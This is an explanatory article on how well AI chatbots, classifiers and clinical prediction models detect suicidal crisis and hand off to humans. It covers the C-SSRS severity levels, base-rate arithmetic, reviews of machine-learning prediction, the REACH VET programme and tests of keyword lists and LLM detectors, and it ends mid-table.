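# How well AI systems detect suicidal crisis and hand off to humans

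## What counts as a suicidal crisis, and what a detector decides

Suicide crisis detection means judging from what a person says or writes whether they may be close to a suicide attempt and need help from a human. Doctors, school staff and crisis-line counsellors have long done this by talking to people, and software now does some of it too. People write to chatbots such as ChatGPT about suicide every day, and the companies that run them have to decide which messages need a more careful reply, which need a helpline number, and which should go to a human.

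In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe general-purpose chatbots as the default form of AI therapy for many people in crisis. They report that up to one in eight US adolescents use chatbots this way, and that by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some of those people may talk about their mental health only with a chatbot.

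### From a wish to be dead to an attempt

The word "suicidal" covers very different states. Suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, ranges from passive to active. A person with passive ideation wishes to be dead, or not to wake up, without thinking of killing themselves. Active ideation is the thought of killing oneself, which may come with a method in mind, some intent to act, or a plan. "Suicidal" also covers actions, from preparatory behaviour, such as giving away valuables or writing a note, to a suicide attempt.

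The best-known tool for ordering this range is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured interview first designed for clinical trials. The full form, reproduced in County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*, has five levels of ideation.

| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | Wishing to be dead or not to wake up |
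| 2. Non-specific active thoughts | Thoughts of killing oneself, but no method, intent or plan |
| 3. Thoughts with a method | Has considered how, without a worked-out plan or any intent to act |
| 4. Some intent | Has some intention of acting, but no specific plan |
| 5. Plan and intent | Has worked out at least part of a plan and has some intent to carry it out |

The interviewer asks everyone the first two questions, and asks the other three only if the person has had active thoughts. For the most severe level reached, the interviewer then rates how often the thoughts come, how long they last, how well the person can control them, what holds the person back, and the reasons for the thoughts. The answers cover the past month and the time in the person's life when they felt most suicidal.

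The form has a separate part for behaviour. An actual attempt is a potentially self-injurious act done with at least some wish to die, even if it causes no injury. The interviewer records an interrupted attempt if someone or something else stops the person before the act, and an aborted attempt if the person stops of their own accord.

Non-suicidal self-injury is a separate category. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) defines it as deliberate damage to one's own body tissue "without conscious suicidal intent". People often do it to relieve acute emotional pain. It still matters for suicide prevention, because Saltz and Leibowicz count past self-injury and past suicide attempts among the most reliable signs of future risk. Therapists teach people who self-injure other ways of coping with the pain, while someone with suicidal thoughts may need a safety plan, which is a written list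 of warning signs, coping strategies and people to contact. Software that labels both groups "self-harm" doesn't show which kind of help a person needs.

The order of the levels does carry information about danger. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) tested the scale in three multisite studies and found that adolescents whose worst-ever ideation had included intent had four times the risk of a later attempt as those with current ideation, a category that included the wish to be dead. A chatbot that sees only the current conversation will usually not know how severe a person's ideation has been at its worst.

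### Why the picture changes within one conversation

People move up and down this range. Saltz and Leibowicz write that a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability "sometimes within a single conversation". They offer this as clinical background and don't say how often it happens, but the C-SSRS makes it plausible. Its options for how long suicidal thoughts last run from a few seconds to more than eight hours, so an episode could begin and end within an hour's chat. The scale also has a category for aborted attempts, because people turn back even after they have started to act.

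The evidence available to the software can also change during a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a question may look ordinary on its own but read very differently after earlier signs of distress. In that case, the danger may have been the same all along, and only the evidence for it is new. Whether the danger or the evidence has changed, a judgment made early in the conversation can be out of date later.

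This is one reason some clinicians distrust risk labels, and Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate in the field over whether to assign them at all. A person labelled low-risk may soon act on suicidal thoughts they never voiced, while someone labelled high-risk may come to harm in the mental health system after the acute distress has passed.

### Spotting, rating and predicting

When a company says that its system detects suicide risk, it may mean any of three things.

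Spotting suicidal language means deciding whether a text expresses suicidal thoughts. Careful readers can check the answer by reading the text, though they will disagree about hints and jokes.

Rating severity means judging how far along the range the writer currently is and whether there is imminent risk, meaning that an attempt is likely very soon unless somebody intervenes. Checking that judgment takes an interview, or at least some follow-up questions. Researchers often use a cutoff on the C-SSRS to rate severity. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, a Korean validation study, put people at level 4 or above in the high-risk group.

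Prediction means estimating whether a person will attempt or die by suicide within some period, and it can be checked only later. It also relies on facts that a message seldom contains, above all past attempts, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

The same flag can be right or wrong depending on what it is taken to mean. Suppose someone writes, "Some nights I wish I just wouldn't wake up. I'm not going to do anything, my sister's coming Friday and I can't wait to see her. I'm just so tired." A classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, flags this as suicidal ideation. As a description of the language, the flag is correct, because the first sentence is a clear example of passive ideation. If the system treats the flag as a sign of imminent risk, it has probably overrated the danger. Going by the message, the writer is at level 1, denies any intent and is looking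 forward to something, though a clinician would still ask about intent. If the flag is a prediction that the writer will attempt suicide within a year, and no attempt follows, the prediction was wrong.

So "false alarm" has three meanings as well. In spotting, it is a flag on a message in which nobody voices a suicidal thought, such as a complaint that "the commute is killing me" or a nursing student's essay question about suicide. In rating, it is treating real suicidal thoughts as an emergency when they are not one. In prediction, it is a flag on a person who did not go on to attempt suicide. That includes people who were in real danger that passed, perhaps because the flag brought help, and it would be odd to call those flags mistakes. Readers of an accuracy figure therefore need to know whether the researchers checked the flags against readers' labels, clinical interviews or death records.

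### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the most widely used estimate of how often chatbot users show signs of suicidal thinking or intent. It estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

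The two numbers measure different things, though people often quote them together. The 0.15% is the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which covers only roughly the top two levels of the C-SSRS. The 0.05% is the share of messages that contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither is the share of users who have any suicidal thoughts.

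Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than 800 million, was about 1.2 million people a week. No newer estimate has replaced it. OpenAI's safety announcements of May 2026 included no new prevalence figure, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November 2026 study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still relies on the 0.15%. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that, as of May 2026, Google had released no comparable data for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot by share of users. Its estimates for the whole market therefore apply OpenAI's ratios to other chatbots, whose share of users grew as OpenAI's fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025.

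OpenAI warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved, and that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement change the result a lot. This sensitivity follows from the arithmetic of rare events and applies to every detector in this field.

### Counting the errors

Imagine a million users in one week, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, voice suicidal planning or intent. That share is the base rate. Now imagine a very good detector, better than anyone should assume, with these results:

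| | Voiced planning or intent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 1,350 of 1,500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly does not flag, here 988,515 of 998,500, or 99%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 1,350 of 11,335, or about 12%. About seven in eight flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only 1% of the people who are not true cases.

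Accuracy, the share of all users classified correctly, does not show this. The detector in the table is 99% accurate, but one that never flagged anybody would be 99.85% accurate.

The low positive predictive value comes from the base rate. In a service for people in distress, where 300 of every 1,000 users express planning or intent, the same detector would flag 270 of them and 7 other users, so 97% of its flags would be right. The likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case, doesn't depend on the base rate. It equals sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, which is 90 in both settings. When true cases are very rare, the odds are still small after being multiplied by 90.

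A company can catch more true cases by lowering the alert threshold, the score above which the system acts, but the system will then also flag more people who are not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its estimate: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." False positives raise the 0.15% estimate, while missed cases lower it. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would amount to 0.1% of users, two thirds of the published figure. OpenAI gave neither precision nor recall for the system behind the estimate, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

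Predicting suicide is much less accurate than spotting suicidal language, even when the language is not in doubt. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that compared assessments of suicidal ideation with later deaths by suicide. As a test for later suicide, expressed ideation had a specificity of 86% and a sensitivity of 41%, which means that about six in ten of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment.

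The positive predictive value, meaning the share of people who voiced suicidal thoughts and later died by suicide, was 1.7% over an average of nine years. This figure comes only from the 29 studies that followed whole groups forward in time. It was 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3%, or about three in a thousand, in groups from outside psychiatric care, who are probably closer to the general users of a chatbot. Plans were a stronger sign than unspecified thoughts, though only four of the studies looked at plans. Results varied widely between studies, with sensitivities from 0 to 97%, so the averages are rough. In McHugh and colleagues' comparison, formal risk scales and statistical models did about as well as voiced suicidal thoughts at predicting suicide.

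The other 997 people still needed a response. McHugh and colleagues call expressed ideation a sign of significant distress and say that every patient who expresses it needs a careful clinical assessment. The finding is evidence against using a suicidal statement to predict death, but it doesn't weaken the case for responding to one.

### From message to human contact

In a working product, these judgments come one after another. A person writes a message, a classifier or the chatbot's own model flags it, the chatbot replies, and sometimes a human gets involved. Often the last step is a cold referral, which gives the person a number or link and leaves them to make contact. Anthropic, for instance, shows users of its chatbot Claude a banner with options to call a helpline or chat with a trained professional.

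OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process with more steps. An adult user names another adult in advance, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, without a transcript.

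The automated step here mostly spots cases and rates them roughly, and the reviewers then rate them more finely. Neither step requires predicting a death, but a person in crisis can be missed at every step. Among users who had named a contact beforehand, if the monitoring caught 90% of the serious cases and the reviewers passed on 90% of those, 19 in every 100 serious cases would still go without a notice.

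## Error rates in suicide risk prediction

Hospitals tried to predict suicide long before companies scanned chats for signs of it. A clinic that knew which patients would later attempt suicide could follow them most closely. Over the past fifty years, researchers have built questionnaires, scales and, more recently, machine-learning models to identify these patients, but most of the results are discouraging.

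*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 50 years of research on these risk factors and concluded that it had been of limited value for understanding or preventing suicide. *Prediction models for suicide attempts and deaths* (Belsher and colleagues, 2019) reviewed statistical models from five countries. According to the summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, most of those models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or better but a positive predictive value of 1% or less. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Franklin's team attributed the failure to the complex causes of each suicide, while Belsher's team attributed it to the rarity of the event.

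### What 53 studies of machine learning found

Researchers hoped machine learning would do better than questionnaires, because it can pick out combinations of risk factors that questionnaires ignore. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, tested this by reviewing studies published up to the end of April 2025. They found 53 usable studies, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They excluded studies that relied on people's own reports. "Self-harm" in this research usually means any deliberate self-poisoning or self-injury, including both suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-injury.

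Most of the models read health records, insurance claims or national registers. Where a study gave results for several alert thresholds, Spittal and colleagues took the one that flags the riskiest 5% of people. Their pooled results were:

| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
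| Self-harm, cohort studies | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Either outcome, cohort studies | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who went on to harm themselves than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

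Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. The 82% comes from case-control studies, which overstate a model's accuracy. In the cohort studies, which follow a group of patients over time, the models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, classifying them as low-risk. Positive predictive values ranged from 6% to 17%, so even at the highest value, about five in six people flagged as high-risk did not later harm themselves or die by suicide. The estimates for suicide are also imprecise, with a likelihood ratio plausibly between about 4 and 22.

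Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older scales. Few studies have tested both on the same patients, so they compared their pooled figures with earlier reviews of the scales. The scales are themselves weak predictors. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict* cites a study of patients treated for self-harm in which most scales did no better than the clinician's or the patient's own rating of the risk, and some did considerably worse.

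The underlying studies are also weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias, and the most common serious fault was how researchers chose patients.

### Why case-control studies look better than they are

In a cohort study, researchers run the model on everyone in a group, such as all patients leaving a psychiatric ward, and check what happened to them later. In a case-control study, researchers select people by outcome, some who have harmed themselves and some who haven't, and test whether the model can tell the two groups apart. Seventeen of the 53 studies used the case-control design.

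The researchers then decide how common the outcome is in their sample, which can inflate the positive predictive value. One American study in the review had 342 patients, and hospitals had treated 51% of them for self-harm. Its model had a positive predictive value of 86%, but its likelihood ratio was only about 6. In a population where 2.1% of people harm themselves, the average across the cohort studies, about 12% of the people the model flagged would do so.

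Case-control studies can also give the model an easy task. A Turkish study in the review, for example, compared people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy volunteers. Clinics instead need to predict which of their many distressed patients will later attempt suicide, and those patients are much more alike than the two groups in the study. Easy comparisons probably explain much of the gap between an AUC of 0.93 in case-control studies of self-harm and 0.80 in cohort studies.

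Spittal and colleagues corrected for the artificial base rate by applying the cohort studies' base rates to both designs, so the two positive predictive values for self-harm are almost equal. They could not correct for the easy comparisons, and the remaining distortion is mostly in the missed cases. The models missed 18% of cases in the case-control studies and 54% in the cohort studies, so a reader who saw only the case-control figures would think that the models catch four cases in five.

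*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found related faults across a wider set of models, including older statistical ones. Some teams trained their models on data recorded up to the moment of the attempt, which no clinic would have when it needed the prediction. Others balanced their data so that attempts looked much more common than they are. That makes a model overestimate everybody's risk unless someone adjusts it afterwards, and the developers had adjusted only one of the 41 models built this way.

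### From likelihood ratio to predictive value

The gap between a respectable likelihood ratio and a poor predictive value follows from a short calculation. Take *N* people, of whom a share *p* will have the outcome. The model produces *N* × *p* × sensitivity true flags, and *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) false ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

true flags ÷ false flags = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

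The odds of the outcome after a flag equal the odds before anyone runs the model (the first bracket) multiplied by the likelihood ratio (the second bracket). The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Spittal and colleagues' pooled likelihood ratios all fall just short of 10, the level they treat as the minimum for clinical use. Giving the models the benefit of the doubt and using 10 produces these results over one year:

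| Outcome and population | Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10 to 9,999 | 10 ÷ 10,009, or 0.1% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 1 to 49 | 10 to 49 | 10 ÷ 59, or 17% |
| Repeat self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 4 to 21 | 40 to 21 | 40 ÷ 61, or 66% |

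The model is equally good in every row, but in the general population 999 of every 1,000 flags are false. Among people a hospital has just treated for self-harm, two thirds of the flags for repeat self-harm are correct.

That 66% covers a whole year, which limits its use to a hospital that mostly wants to know about the next few days or weeks. Shortening the window lowers the base rate. After discharge from a psychiatric ward, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even if a model had a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the pooled studies achieved, only about 30% of the patients it flagged would harm themselves within those four weeks. A ratio that high usually requires a specificity of 97% or more, and a model that strict will miss most of the patients who go on to harm themselves.

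More complex models have not solved this problem. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* compared a simple model with a combination of several complex ones, using US mental health visits to predict suicide attempts within 90 days. With the highest-scoring 1% of visits flagged, the combination had a sensitivity of 18% and a positive predictive value of 11%, compared with 16% and 10% for the simple model.

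Some studies report better figures, especially for adolescents. Liu and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts, but only five of the studies had tested their model on an outside group, and nine had measured everything at a single point in time. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (So and Yeo, 2026) also measured everything at a single point in time, training models on survey answers from 448,798 Korean school students. The AUC was about 0.86, and between 23% and 27% of flagged students had attempted suicide. However, the survey asked about attempts in the previous twelve months, so the models were identifying past attempts, and the results are little evidence of how well they would predict future ones.

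### What guidelines tell clinicians to do

*Self-harm* (2024), the current English guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), draws on the older evidence. It advises clinicians not to use risk tools, scales, or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. They should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe, and write a "risk formulation", an account worked out with the patient of what makes them more and less safe.

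NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) applies the same approach to every mental health practitioner in England and calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable". It reports that five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide in the UK each day, and that clinicians had rated four of the five as low or no risk at their last contact.

That figure alone doesn't show how informative the rating was, because that also depends on how many patients got each label. If clinicians had rated 95% of all their patients low risk, and 80% of the deaths occurred in that group, the other 5% would have died at nearly five times the rate of the low-risk patients, and the rating would have carried real information. The figure is still a very good reason not to send someone home without help because they were rated low risk.

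American bodies give advice on screening for suicide risk that looks contradictory. *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel on preventive care, recommends screening adults for depression but finds too little evidence to say whether screening them for suicide risk does more good than harm. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to screen every patient treated mainly for a behavioural health condition, using a validated tool, and to assess those who screen positive. This requirement has been part of a new performance goal since January 2026 (Moura, 2025, *Suicide Prevention Month*). The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Screening for Suicide Risk in Clinical Practice* goes further and advises screening everyone aged 12 and over.

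Much of the conflict arises because the three bodies address different practices. The Task Force considered screening all adults, among whom cases are rare, and it asked for more evidence without advising against screening. The Joint Commission covers psychiatric patients, many of whom have suicidal thoughts. Its screening tools contain questions about current thoughts, and a clinician talks with patients who answer yes. NICE objects to using a score to predict behaviour or decide who receives care.

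### The case for using the models anyway

Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that blanket criticism of suicide prediction models is "not evidence-based". They reviewed 167 models and found that researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of patients. In those tests the median AUC was 0.81, comparable to models in heart and lung medicine, and cardiologists use such models routinely. Five of the suicide models also had adequate calibration, meaning the predicted risks roughly matched what happened. For example, about 2% of the people given a 2% risk had the outcome. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also point out that the evidence review behind NICE's advice on risk tools included only two studies. Seyedsalehi and Fazel make the same complaint about NICE at greater length in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*.

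The complaint about NICE's evidence is fair, though their own evidence is not strong either. They rated every study that developed a model, and 27 of the 29 external validations, at high risk of bias.

The two reviews disagree more about how to use the numbers than about the numbers themselves. An AUC of 0.81 means that a model ranks people fairly well, but nearly every flag can still be false. One example, which appears in both reviews, is a model that Simon and colleagues built in 2018 from US health records. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides over the following 90 days, yet only 0.3% of the flags for suicide came before a death.

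Whether three in a thousand is too few depends on what happens after someone is flagged. That rate might justify a phone call, but not detention. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which a programme of contact and follow-up was cost-effective if the model detected at least 17% of cases at a specificity of 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, the model had to detect at least 36%. The pooled cohort models detect about 45% at that specificity, which exceeds both thresholds. Following up false alarms may also be worthwhile. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most of the people its model wrongly flagged had many of the same strong risk factors as people who did attempt suicide, and argues that they should get outreach too.

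Spittal and colleagues answer that more than half of the people who will harm themselves score below the threshold, and would miss out on help that could have worked. Brief follow-up contact, safety planning and talking therapies have all reduced repeat self-harm in patients who were not sorted by risk. If a service can offer these to everyone, the score adds little. Many services can't, so clinicians have to choose whom to help first, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that they currently do so on subjective judgment alone. A model that ranks patients fairly well could help them choose, provided that nobody is refused help because of a low score.

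### What happened when a health system tried it

The US Veterans Health Administration has acted on such a model since 2017 through its REACH VET programme (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Every month, the model uses diagnoses, medication, past suicide attempts and use of care to estimate the risk of suicide over the next 30 days for everyone who has used the administration's services in the past two years. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk at each facility, which came to about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' own clinicians, who review the treatment, contact the patients and offer extra support such as a safety plan.

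The ranking finds people at high risk. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* reports that in early validation studies the flagged group died by suicide at 30 to 60 times the usual rate. It is harder to tell whether the programme helps them, because people enter the top 0.1% at a very bad time in their lives and many would improve anyway.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by making three comparisons in a study of 173,313 people. They measured how patients changed from the six months before a flag to the six months after it, and compared that with the change in patients who scored just below the cutoff. Then they subtracted the same difference for similar patients in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Any remaining improvement should be due to the programme.

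The flagged patients missed fewer appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more of them got a new safety plan. The probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by five percentage points relative to the comparison groups. That is a large effect, but it calls for some caution because it was only two points before McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But clinicians who watch patients more closely will probably record more of their attempts, which would hide part of any benefit.

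By December 2018, clinicians were trying to contact 86% of the patients the programme flagged and reaching 71% of those, or about six in ten flagged patients. The evaluation included all flagged patients, whether or not clinicians reached them.

The evaluation of the programme found no effect on deaths. Suicide was rare even among the patients the model ranked as highest risk. When McCarthy and colleagues ran the model on data from the years before the programme, 92 of the 36,602 patients in the top 0.1%, or about one in 400, had died by suicide within six months. None of these patients had received extra help because of their score.

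Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, repeated the analysis with more patients and up to two years of follow-up, and again found no effect on suicide or on deaths from all causes. The estimated risk of suicide among patients in the programme was 1.18 times the risk expected without it at six months, 1.25 times at twelve and 0.92 times at twenty-four. All three estimates are statistically compatible with no effect, but also with a modest benefit or harm, since Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients.

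The best outcome evidence supports only a limited case for prediction. Flagging patients and then giving them more care from their existing clinicians seems to have reduced suicide attempts, but nobody has shown that it saves lives. The studies also can't separate the model's effect from that of the extra care. Patients chosen by their doctors for the same care might have done just as well.

### From health records to conversations

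The odds calculation works for any detector, including one that reads chats. But the sensitivities and specificities in this research don't apply to chat detectors, because the models used different data and had a different target. Most used diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits, and in a few cases clinicians' notes, to predict what a patient would do over the following months.

A chatbot instead uses what the person says at the time, which health records mostly lack. Neither kind of system can account for information missing from its data. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model for legal involved veterans* notes that the model does not consider trouble with the law. Yet veterans in contact with the Veterans Health Administration's justice programmes die by suicide at nearly four times the rate of its other patients.

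NHS England warns that many people who act on suicidal impulses had no plan to do so even minutes earlier. A risk score built from last year's records cannot reflect changes that fast, but an AI system might detect them during a live conversation, as long as the person keeps typing.

If a company treated a flag on an ordinary user's chat as a forecast of suicide, the flag's accuracy would be close to the top row of the odds table, where one flag in a thousand is correct over a year. Far fewer would be correct over a single night. A flag that means "this person may be having suicidal thoughts now" indicates something much more common than suicide, and its accuracy depends on how well software detects suicidal language, which studies of health records did not measure. NICE's advice against rationing care by score is still relevant to such a system, so a user who asks for help should get it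 regardless of how the classifier scored their messages.

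## How software detects suicidal language in text

A detector of suicidal language scores text and passes the result to the part of the product that shows a helpline or alerts a person. Engineers decide how much text to give it, how to score that text, and what form the result should take. Published error rates depend heavily on these decisions and on which texts the researchers chose for the test.

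### What goes in and what comes out

Moderation tools, which companies use to screen for content that breaks their rules, score messages one at a time, but a single message can be ambiguous. "I can't do this anymore" could be about a marriage, a job or being alive. Including the whole conversation often makes the meaning clear, although safety filters tend to fail more over many turns. An account's history would add past disclosures, but the company would have to keep a record of what users said when they were most distressed.

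Detection software can return a yes-or-no flag, a category, a severity level or a number. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, returns separate scores for self-harm in general, intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm. Companies that build on the tool can set their own alert thresholds.

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested whether those scores also show how severe a case is. A psychiatrist had sorted 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum about suicide, into four levels based on the C-SSRS: a mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, passive ideation or serious distress, active ideation with signs of planning, and an attempt or immediate danger. No other method in the study was better than the tool at separating the upper two levels from the lower two. But the tool put 69 of the 123 planning posts, and 21 of the 54 passive ones, in the top level.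 A company that relied on it to grade severity would treat many people who only wish they were dead as if they were attempting suicide or in immediate danger.

### Four kinds of detector

Detectors can mistake an idiom for suicidal language, as in this invented message: "Group project with Josh again, kill me now." They can also miss suicidal language that is indirect, as in this one: "Found a home for the cat and paid the rent to the end of the month. Nobody will have to worry about me after that."

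A keyword list, or lexicon, flags any text that contains a listed phrase. It would flag the Josh message for "kill me" and miss the cat message, which has no words about death. Adding phrases about pets and rent would mostly flag people who are moving house. Lists are still useful because they are fast and cheap, and anyone can check why they flagged a message.

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of terms written for teenagers and GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from 2024, on 171,468 phone entries by 22 people aged 13 to 18. The entries ranged from chat messages to web searches, and trained raters labelled only 749 of them, or 0.44%, as related to suicide. The list and the LLM each caught 86% of these, but 57% of the list's flags were right, compared with 36% of the LLM's. The list therefore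 produced roughly 490 false flags and the LLM 1,150, even though both correctly ignored more than 99% of the other entries. The researchers had refined the list on similar phone text and gave the LLM only a few examples, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

Most of the correctly flagged entries were not emergencies. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one larger group and found that about half concerned suicide. Of those, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only about 15% expressed the writer's own serious, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The team then asked GPT-4o mini to pick out serious, current statements writers made about themselves. It found 65% of them, but two thirds of its picks were wrong. It had trouble distinguishing "missed the bus kms" ("kms" is short for "kill myself") from "thinking about kms".

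A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Simple versions count words. Later ones turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and learn which embeddings go with suicidal posts. Such a classifier may not flag the Josh message if its examples included plenty of jokes. The cat message is harder to classify because most texts about cats and rent have nothing to do with suicide.

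Classifiers also do badly on anything rare in their training examples. Krishnan and colleagues trained four classifiers on their Reddit posts. The two that used word frequencies never assigned a post to the passive level, which had only about 43 training examples. One of these two still had the second-highest accuracy of any method in the study because it did well on the common levels.

Some companies run a small classifier alongside the chatbot, so that detection doesn't depend on the chatbot's own reply. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. An embedding model flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower LLM then checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms. The LLM never checks messages that the embedding model fails to flag, so it can't correct those misses.

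A user of the chatbot Ash had explained a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave the user crisis resources.

The most flexible option is to give a large language model written definitions and ask it to classify the text. A current model would very likely treat the Josh message as a joke. It could read the cat message as someone putting their affairs in order or as someone emigrating, perhaps depending on how the instructions are worded. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models at the time had serious trouble with hints like this.

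In Krishnan and colleagues' test, LLMs working from a psychiatrist's definitions graded severity better than the moderation tool did. The best LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the moderation tool. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged here over the four severity levels. Bigger models, such as Claude Fable 5 at 0.52, did not score higher. Every method had the most trouble with passive ideation, which is hard to tell from general distress. The psychiatrist who wrote the definitions also labelled all the posts, so part of the LLMs' lead may come from matching that one person's judgment.

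Some researchers don't want an LLM to make the final judgment. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had an LLM answer factual questions about each exchange and then applied fixed rules that two clinicians had settled on, so anyone can trace a decision to a rule. But the system assumed the more dangerous possibility whenever a fact was unclear, and its rate of false crisis alarms was 48%, compared with 28% when the same LLM judged the exchanges directly. The clinicians saw the higher false alarm rate and chose to keep the cautious approach.

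### Where the labels come from

Training or testing a detector requires examples that someone has labeled with the right answers. The standard datasets of 2019 gave each Reddit user one risk level based on their posting history. These datasets got the field started, but they are poorly suited to a chatbot filter, which has to judge single messages from people who may never have posted in a forum about suicide.

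Newer datasets label individual texts. For *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had four mental health professionals label Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis, including rape and domestic violence as well as self-harm and suicidal ideation. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, used language models to write 1,800 messages, which two clinicians labelled.

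Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Clinicians agreed much more on some judgments than on others.

| What the clinicians judged | Texts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis or no crisis | 1,800 simulated messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 0.99 |
| Severity, with partial credit for near misses | 20 Reddit posts (Krishnan and colleagues) | 0.94 to 0.96 |
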